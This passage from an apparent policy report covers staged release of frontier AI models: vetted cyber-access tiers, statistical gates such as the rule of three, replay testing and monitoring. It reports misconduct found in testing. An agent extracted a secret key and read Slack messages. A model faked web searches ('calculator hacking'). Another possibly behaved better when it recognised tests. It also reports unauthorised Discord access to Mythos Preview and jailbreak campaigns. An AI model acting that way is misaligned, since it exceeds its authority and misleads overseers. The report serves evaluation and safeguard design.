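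Developers can ease the trade-off by setting stricter limits only for some users. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers high-risk, so other customers do not face the same limits. Better training can reduce both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

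Developers should publish a classifier's rates of missed attacks and false alarms together, measured at the same setting. Either rate alone is easy to improve by making the classifier stricter or more lenient.

### Anthropic's release hold and its training delay

A developer whose classifiers miss too many attacks can also postpone the release. Anthropic did this in autumn 2026, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers fell short of the standard it believed more capable models needed. The pause delayed some launches.

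News reports confused this delay with a different one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quoted Amodei's passage about the classifiers but gave six weeks as the length of the release delay. That figure applies to the training of a future model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

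Amodei also mentioned a third delay, in which Anthropic limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Better misuse classifiers would not have been enough in that case, because a model can take unauthorised actions even when no user is malicious.

The release hold is a clear case of a developer withholding a model because its safeguards fell short. It probably cost Anthropic sales, which makes it more convincing than a promise to be careful. But in the passage CyberScoop quoted, Amodei didn't give the standard the safeguards had to meet or the classifiers' error rates. Customers and regulators would need both to tell whether a later release had met the standard or Anthropic had lowered it.

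## Who gets access first

A developer whose safeguards are too weak for a public release may still be able to release a model to a small group it can vet and monitor. Depending on whom the developer chooses, this stage will mainly uncover faults, produce fixes or show how people normally use the model.

### What different users contribute

Professional testers find more faults when the developer shows them more of the system. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told four private red-teaming companies which stage of its safeguards had blocked each request, so they could focus on likely weak points. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Professional testing reveals little about everyday use, because the testers' job is to misuse the model.

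Defenders, such as the companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software, can fix the vulnerabilities the model finds. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that models were finding so many vulnerabilities that the bottleneck in security had become checking, disclosing and patching them. A developer should therefore favour organisations that can ship fixes quickly and whose code many others rely on.

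Ordinary customers' use shows how well the model and its safeguards handle normal work. Security engineers are a poor substitute because they set off far more false alarms than most people. But a developer can't vet millions of ordinary customers individually, so they usually get access last.

### How developers vet early users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals access to the company's strongest models with fewer blocks. Its public rules are unusually detailed, and it has had three tiers since 6 October 2026.

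| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised high-risk attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
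| Security the applicant must have | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Also background checks, controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic | Also single sign-on and malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals prove their identity with an official photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations give their registration number. Anthropic then knows whom to hold responsible, but not what they intend, so applicants also describe their work. Those seeking Red Team Access must support that description with evidence. A testing firm can cite its accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability, but a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

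The security requirements exist because an attacker could still gain access through an honest user whose employer is careless. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they meet these requirements, which is a weaker check than an inspection. The contract terms prohibit some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. By default, they also limit members to work on their own organisation's systems, and a firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval.

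Logging helps catch people who pass these checks and then misuse the model. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread over many requests, though some customers are exempt. The programme also caps the number of people with access. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. A developer can also cap requests, which would restrict what someone could do with a stolen account.

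OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company relies on identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. It also required individual members to use hardware security keys from 1 September.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

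In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers, and wanted defenders to fix the vulnerabilities first. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

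Anthropic also said that before offering models of this class at scale, it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It did not say how well the safeguards had to perform or when it expected to have them.

Outsiders gained access to the model almost immediately. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord channel had been using it regularly. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group guessed where the model was by using that person's access and information leaked about Anthropic's past practices. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment. Anthropic later revoked the access, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity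 centre, Cal-CSIC.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet its security requirements first. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, though that figure does not show how many they had fixed.

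On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that sufficiently robust safeguards did not yet exist. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public and upgraded the Glasswing partners to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer cyber safeguards. Anthropic now judged its own safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Its evidence included a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

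Anthropic had relaxed a different requirement, precision, which makes the week between the two statements less suspicious than it looks. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but Fable's were deliberately imprecise and passed most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Blocking too much is a reasonable way to release a model sooner, but nobody could have predicted it from the condition Anthropic set in April. The US government soon forced the company to suspend both models for a time.

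### GPT-5.6 and customers the government approved

Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners itself, after discussions with US officials. OpenAI had less freedom with GPT-5.6, because two White House offices asked it to limit the release to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

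The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan describe in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). OpenAI did not identify the customers or say what kinds of organisation they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the group was suited to finding faults, repairing software or showing how the model would normally be used.

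OpenAI had shown the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI objected that the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and said it should not become "the long-term default". The company cooperated because it considered this the surest way to a broad release within weeks. It also wanted to work with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

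OpenAI planned to admit more companies the following week and hoped for general release "in the coming weeks". It did not name a test result that would end the preview. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that everyone would get the model two days later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official denied having given OpenAI a green light and said that "no such permission is required or granted", although OpenAI had just spent almost two weeks serving only customers the government had cleared.

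The preview lasted 13 days, which is long enough for twenty companies to report blocked requests and delays but too short for them to do much to secure the world's software. At Commey's illustrative baseline rates, a window of that length gives defenders only about an 8% chance of deploying their fixes in time.

### GPT-6 Astra and stages for functions

OpenAI phased in both who could use Astra and which functions they could use. On 3 September it opened the model to a limited group of organisations in Daybreak. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got access first so they could address vulnerabilities.

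OpenAI intended the division by function to last longer. Ordinary customers would get Astra for writing, coding and research, with tight limits on cyber work. At first, OpenAI reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of alpha testers, but it planned to extend access to defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. A customer could therefore have Astra through the general release and still be waiting for access to advanced cyber work.

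According to the system card, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small attack that shows whether a vulnerability is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced techniques, such as chaining several exploits.

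When OpenAI introduced the tiers for GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 August, it said that Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers and other checks around the model but leaves the refusals trained into it. Daybreak Red offers a separately trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95% of the advanced requests, compared with 2% for Sol with Daybreak Blue. The tiers also addressed a complaint from defenders, many of whom had met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

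Dividing a release by function gives most customers the benefits of a model sooner, but it relies more on the safeguards. An attacker who wanted to use Mythos Preview first had to get into a restricted system. With Astra, any paying customer already has an account, and anyone who can jailbreak the model in effect gains the access reserved for a more trusted stage.

By the end of September, OpenAI had also built a set of always-on agents, called dots, on Astra. The launch documents gave the order in which groups would get access for advanced cyber work, but no date or condition for moving from the alpha testers to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI wrote only that it would expand authorised work "over time", with more precise safeguards and stronger verification.

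### What each company said about the next stage

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First users | About 50 organisations, chosen to secure important software | Around 20 undisclosed companies | Daybreak organisations, with a few testers for advanced cyber work |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI, with government approval | OpenAI |
| Main reason for the limit | A head start for defenders, and no adequate safeguards | A government request over security | Critical cyber ability |
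| Condition for the next stage | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | None published | None published for advanced cyber work |
| Timing given in advance | None | "Coming weeks" | "Coming days" for paying customers, none for Daybreak Blue |
| What followed | A safeguarded model of the same class after nine weeks | General release after 13 days | Wider access to the model, with cyber work still restricted |

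Only Anthropic published a criterion for widening access, and it was too vague for an outsider to tell when the company had met it. It was still more useful than a date because readers could learn from it what kind of evidence to ask for, and in June Anthropic published test results that bore on it. With GPT-5.6, the public learned when OpenAI hoped to widen access but had no way to tell what might prevent that.

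OpenAI published its reasons for judging Astra's safeguards sufficient for the main release, but it published no condition for the most dangerous function, where one would have mattered most. Anthropic's October rules leave a similar gap. The rules specify what an applicant must show to join a tier, but not what Anthropic must observe before it opens a tier to more people or loosens that tier's safeguards.

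### Fairness and security

Limited access leaves most defenders out. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 had Mythos Preview at the time, or at most one in 500 of those that would need such tools. A small hospital with no security team is unlikely to get access, although it may be an easier target than a bank.

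A few well-chosen users can protect many others. If the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. AI developers can also subsidise defenders who could not otherwise afford the model. After attacks on American water systems, for instance, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help.

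A better answer is to share the model's results more widely than the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how, from 21 August, its Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their products the same way. Far more organisations can then benefit, while the ability to write attacks stays restricted. But someone still has to review and install each patch, and the hospital may lack staff for that too.

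Partners may also gain an advantage over their competitors. The first Glasswing group included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that selective access lets the developers make money from models too dangerous for general sale. Once partners had used their free credits, Mythos Preview cost them more than twice what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5.

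A flaw in a big security vendor's products endangers all its customers, so leaving those vendors out would not have solved this. A developer can instead admit competing vendors at the same time, keep the exclusive period short and require partners to share what they learn. Anthropic said its partners would share information and best practices "to the extent they're able", which lets a company keep its most valuable lessons to itself.

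Outsiders cannot check a selection for favouritism if the rules are secret. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics warned that the government's informal process, which had no published criteria or appeal, gave it unchecked power over which companies could reach the market. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the process "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". A developer that chooses in private invites the same suspicion, although it has less power than a government.

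Anthropic's programme suggests that a company can publish its access rules without greatly helping impostors, because Anthropic asks for evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public register. Anthropic also tells most applicants how long a decision should take, and lets those it rejects apply again after seven days. But they must reapply to the company that rejected them, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

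Finally, every early user could leak access. If, for example, 200 organisations each had 25 approved users, and each user had a one in 10,000 chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak during the year would be about 39%. The Discord group got in through a contractor rather than one of the selected partners, so stricter vetting of partners would not have stopped it.

Anthropic could at least cut the group off, because it hosted the model. But the company did not say it was investigating until Bloomberg asked about the group, two weeks into the release. That suggests its monitoring had missed the group. A developer that relies on a short list of users should check traffic against that list from the first day, including traffic from its own contractors.

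## When to move from limited to broad access

A criterion for widening access, which OpenAI did not publish for GPT-5.6, needs five parts if outsiders are to check it.

| Part | Example for an AI agent | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of tasks in which the agent does damage that nobody authorised | The developer reports whichever figure improved |
| Pass value | Below one in 100,000, with 95% confidence | Almost any result can count as good enough |
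| Minimum use | 300,000 tasks | A quiet stage passes because little happened in it |
| Minimum time | Four weeks | A busy first day passes before anyone has reported a problem |
| Consequence of failure | One event delays the next stage, and two end the current one | The developer decides how much bad news matters after hearing it |

A model should not move to broad access based on time alone, because a month can contain very little use. If 50 organisations each run ten tasks a day, a 30-day stage produces 15,000 tasks. If they each run 1,000 a day, it produces 1.5 million. A minimum time is still useful alongside a minimum number of tasks, because some jobs, such as payroll, run only once a month, and customers may take weeks to notice damage.

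The developer should write the criterion before the stage begins, for the same reason it should set its risk tolerance before testing. Ziosi and colleagues write that in standard risk management, an organisation sets its criteria during planning and later judges the risk against them.

A study by OpenAI researchers illustrates the value of committing to a test in advance. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They registered their hypotheses and froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. They hypothesised that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model, but overall they were not. The method did better in eight of the 11 categories of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least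 1.5. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), compares the two approaches only for categories with changes that large. The paper reports the less flattering overall result because the researchers had committed to that test.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a model completes n sessions without a harmful event. If the true rate of such events is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

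p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

Ten thousand sessions without a harmful event do not rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000. At 100 million sessions a day, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful events a day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 sessions are too few to tell.

A developer should therefore work backwards from the harm it will accept. If it will tolerate at most 100 harmful events across 100 million sessions a day, the rate can be no higher than one in a million, and showing this takes about 3 million clean sessions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a rule that gives an AI agent more freedom after ten clean runs. Ten clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% would be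 expected to fail five times in 1,000 unsupervised actions, and would have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

A developer can still pass after one failure but needs more evidence. To show a failure rate below one in a million at 95% confidence, it needs about 3 million sessions with no failures, 4.7 million with one, or 6.3 million with two. *CORE-RL* (2026) found a similar pattern for software that controls a simulated robot. Showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence took 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, and 105 with two.

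Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change an evaluator's estimate of a model's risk. Suppose the evaluator thinks the model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000. If it gives none in 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two possible rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate to about 7%. Kaur concludes that current tests are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

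### Checking the results more than once

A developer under pressure to launch will want to check the results often. Suppose it plans to broaden access if it sees no events in 3 million sessions. If it has seen one, it continues to 4.7 million sessions and broadens access if the total is still one. It applies the same rule to two events at 6.3 million sessions and three at 7.8 million. Each check on its own has a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is exactly one in a million, but the chance that the model passes at least one of the four is about 11%.

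The remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. For example, the developer could check at 3.5 million sessions and open the gate only if there have been no events. After exactly one event, it would continue to 5.2 million and open the gate if there had been no second. The chance of passing a model at the limit is then just under 5% in total:

e^(−3.5) + 3.5 × e^(−5.2) ≈ 0.0495

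Restarting the count causes the same problem. If the developer makes an ineffective fix after each failed attempt and starts again, a model at the limit has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Stopping a stage early because of harm is different, because it never widens access to a dangerous model. A developer can therefore stop whenever it sees harm, but should wait for a planned check before widening access. If a second event means the model can no longer pass, continuing the stage only exposes more people.

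### Why the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that sessions in the limited stage are independent and resemble later ones. Vetted users break this assumption because developers choose them for being unlikely to attack anyone. Three million clean sessions from banks and hospitals are almost no evidence of how often a criminal would succeed. Estimates of accident rates have the same problem. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that runs under human review measure the failure rate with review, but the person giving the agent more freedom needs to know the rate without it.

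Attackers also change how often a model answers dangerous requests. A model can refuse every such request for a month and then answer thousands after someone publishes a jailbreak. Observing more clean sessions before the jailbreak would not have helped predict this.

Sessions are also not independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that tasks linked by memory or tool use, as in agents' work, violate the independence assumption. Failures can also cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that when a language model solved variations of school mathematics problems, a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates. If each of 50 organisations repeatedly runs its own 200 jobs, three million sessions cover only 10,000 different jobs. For a job the model has never seen, the limit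 is then closer to 3 in 10,000 than to one in a million.

Small changes in a question's wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another AI model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more effective. With one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, would give a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

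Finally, a developer can count only the events it notices. If its monitoring catches a share d of harmful events, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), so missing half of them doubles the limit. The developer can estimate d by planting test incidents and measuring the share that its monitoring catches.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Some failures are so rare that they appear only after general release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict them from a smaller test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, then examined how the highest probability rises as the number of questions grows.

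They found a regular pattern in the worst cases. If Q(n) is the probability of a harmful answer that only one question in n exceeds, then

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test questions. For illustration, suppose the probability is one in a million (10^−6) for the worst question in 100 and one in 10,000 (10^−4) for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 questions and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst question in 100,000 would then get a harmful answer about one time in 60, although none of the first 1,000 got one more often than one time in 10,000.

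When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and did not study attackers who adapt or users who start to use the model differently. Their method can therefore make up for a small sample but not an unrepresentative one.

The method requires a developer to measure very small probabilities, which takes a lot of computation if it has to ask the same question tens of thousands of times. Angell and colleagues developed an approach that needs fewer answers. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collected answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer based on how likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version gives a certain answer one time in ten and the original is 1,000 times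 less likely to give it, the original's rate is one in 10,000. The team could estimate rates of this size from about 500 answers.

They also showed how much a test can miss by asking each question only once. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful questions, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the team sampled 10,000 answers per question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. These experiments used small models and single questions, so the method still needs testing on agents that work through long tasks.

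This method requires access to the weights, which outside testers usually lack. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) needed only a model's answers. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long outputs. However, they generated the prompts artificially and caution that the results do not estimate how often this happens in real use.

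### Replaying old work with a new model

A developer can make its test more representative by giving the new model requests that users have already made. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They removed the old model's last answer from each conversation, had the new model write its own, and used a grader model to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI could then compare these forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release.

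The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a type of banned content changed substantially, the replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did so in seven. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which OpenAI can reduce. OpenAI warns that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

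Outsiders can run a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. According to OpenAI, 95% of forecasts made this way were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every task. Another language model simulated their tools' responses so that neither model could damage live systems. A monitor then flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags of this severity or higher, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

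Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks, or 55 such actions a day for an agent that handled a million tasks a day.

The fall from 73 flags to 34 is probably too large to be chance, but Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised some of the tests. Its written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks in which either model showed such signs still left Astra with about 57% fewer flags, so awareness expressed in the written reasoning does not explain the improvement. Unexpressed awareness could still have contributed, and the monitor relied on written reasoning, which reveals less about Astra than about Sol.

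OpenAI treats the replay mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because outside customers work differently. A developer should therefore replay past work from the group it is about to admit, where privacy rules allow. Most developers already have customers using an older model, so they can learn how the new model would handle those customers' tasks without exposing anyone to it.

### What a limited stage can reveal

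| Risk | What a limited stage reveals | Evidence needed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and unauthorised actions by the model | A lot, if the tasks resemble those of the next group | Replays of the next group's past work |
| Determined misuse | Little, because vetted users seldom attack | Paid attackers, tests of each safeguard and intelligence about real attackers |
| Slow social effects, such as emotional dependence or loss of skills | Almost nothing | Long studies with a comparison group |

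For determined misuse, developers can count hours of skilled attack instead of sessions. Fable 5 went through 1,000 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit, and the true rate could be as high as one universal jailbreak every 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. But real attackers learn as they go, so later hours may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

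Better attackers provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur gives the illustrative case of a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If one in 1,000 prompts from a fixed set drew a harmful answer from an unsafe model, and one in 2,000 did from a safe one, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to lower the odds as much. A campaign that breaks both kinds of model equally often provides no evidence, even if its success rate is high. Developers can estimate these rates by having testers attack some models with known weaknesses and others that have already withstood strong attacks.

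Slow social effects are harder to fit into a release schedule. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, and effects on hiring may appear only when most employers have the model. Waiting for complete evidence could take years, by which time the model would be obsolete. A developer can reasonably require a long-term study to begin before general release, with some randomly chosen customers getting the model a few months later for comparison. The developer should not treat a preview without reported problems as evidence that these effects are absent.

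### Lessons from drug trials and software updates

Drug companies also test their products on successively larger groups, typically a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients and then thousands. Monitoring continues after approval because some side effects are very rare. As Kaur recounts, regulators once accepted the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, they began to require trials large enough to detect a given effect, with methods registered beforehand.

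AI developers can adopt both rules. They can also set up independent committees like those that review a trial's results while it is running and can recommend stopping it. This lets the committee respond to early signs of harm without giving the company repeated chances to declare success.

But drug trials recruit people with the condition the drug is meant to treat, so participants at least partly resemble later patients. AI developers choose early users partly because they do not resemble the people most likely to cause harm. Trial participants also consent to the risk, whereas victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have heard of the model. And a drug's formula stays the same during a trial, while developers often change a model or its safeguards between stages. After a substantial change, results from the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

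Software companies often send an update to about 1% of users first. They compare its crash rate with that of the old version over the same period, and automatic systems halt the update if it performs worse. AI developers can use the same method to catch accidents. Choosing the 1% at random matters because volunteers may use a model differently from other users.

Releasing a model to a small percentage of accounts first works less well against misuse than against software faults. A crash usually shows up quickly, and reinstalling the old version fixes it, but that doesn't recover a stolen database. Attackers can also improve their chances of getting access by opening many accounts. If the developer randomly selects 1% of accounts, someone who opens 100 has a 63% chance that at least one will be selected. The developer should therefore select verified people rather than accounts.

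### An illustrative schedule

Heron is a hypothetical AI agent that manages files, writes code and sends messages. Its developer has 10 million users, who would each give Heron an average of 1.25 tasks a day. In the table, a damaging action is one that deletes data, spends money or reveals secrets without the user's specific approval. Reviewers decide whether each case counts without knowing how close Heron is to passing. All the numbers are illustrative.

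| Gate | Evidence | Pass | Hold | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From staff to outside testers | 35,000 tasks over at least two weeks | No damaging actions | One damaging action | Two or more: return to an isolated test network |
| From outside testers to 50 vetted organisations | 1,000 hours of paid attacks over at least four weeks | No universal jailbreak | One: fix it and repeat the 1,000 hours | A second: return to staff use |
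| From 50 organisations to 1% of users | 350,000 tasks over at least four weeks, and 1,000 hours of attacks on the safeguards that ordinary users will get | No damaging actions and no universal jailbreak | One of either | Two or more of either: return to outside testers |
| From 1% of users to everyone | 3.5 million tasks over at least four weeks, and a public reward for jailbreaks | No damaging actions, and a fix for every universal jailbreak within a day | One damaging action, or a fix that takes up to a week | Two or more damaging actions, or a jailbreak that still works after a week: return to the 50 organisations |

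After one damaging action, the developer can leave Heron unchanged and run about 50% more tasks. Heron then passes if there is no second damaging action. This is the plan with two checks described earlier, and it gives 95% limits of one in 10,000 tasks at the staff gate, one in 100,000 at the gate after the 50 organisations, and one in a million at the last gate. Alternatively, the developer can correct the fault and restart the count, but only once per gate.

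General release would bring 12.5 million tasks a day, so even a model at the last limit would take about 12 damaging actions daily. A developer that found this unacceptable would need a longer stage or an additional one for, say, 10% of users. The schedule also assumes that no single damaging action would be catastrophic. If one could be, the developer would need strong evidence from other sources before giving anyone access, because a staged release might reveal the problem only after the catastrophe.

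Suppose Heron reaches the 50 organisations. On day 19, a customer asks it to free up disk space and remove anything the company doesn't need. Heron deletes a folder of old backups. The customer has other copies and does not complain. The product team argues the event should not count because the customer asked for deletions, but the reviewers count it because nobody approved that particular deletion. One event is not enough to end the stage, so the 50 organisations keep their access.

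On day 28, Heron has completed 350,000 tasks without another damaging action, and the new round of attacks has found no universal jailbreak. The product team now points out that one event in 350,000 tasks is well below the limit of one in 100,000. But with only one event observed, the true rate could still be as high as one in 74,000, which is above the limit, so the result is a hold.

Leaving Heron unchanged would mean continuing to 520,000 tasks, which would take another two weeks, while correcting the fault and restarting the count would take at least four. But if the fault occurs once in 350,000 tasks, leaving it in place would lead to about ten damaging actions in the 3.5 million tasks of the next stage, and two would be enough to send Heron back.

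The developer therefore retrains Heron to ask before deleting files that it did not create, and starts again from zero. It also repeats the attacks, since retraining can weaken other safeguards. Restarting raises the chance of passing a model at the limit from 5% to almost 10%, because the model gets a second attempt. Four weeks after the restart, Heron has completed another 350,000 tasks with no damaging actions, and the testers have found no universal jailbreak. The developer then gives 1% of users access.

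## Monitoring, pausing and withdrawing a release

Once Heron is on general release, its developer has no further gates at which it must review the evidence, so it has to detect problems through monitoring. The mildest response is to pause expansion, so that current users keep access but no new ones are admitted. A stronger response is to narrow access, for example by switching off one tool or going back to vetted customers. The strongest is to withdraw the model and return everyone to an earlier one. Narrowing access and returning to an earlier model are both forms of rollback.

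### What to watch

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers and sorts post-deployment monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Category | Question | Example for Heron |
|---|---|---|
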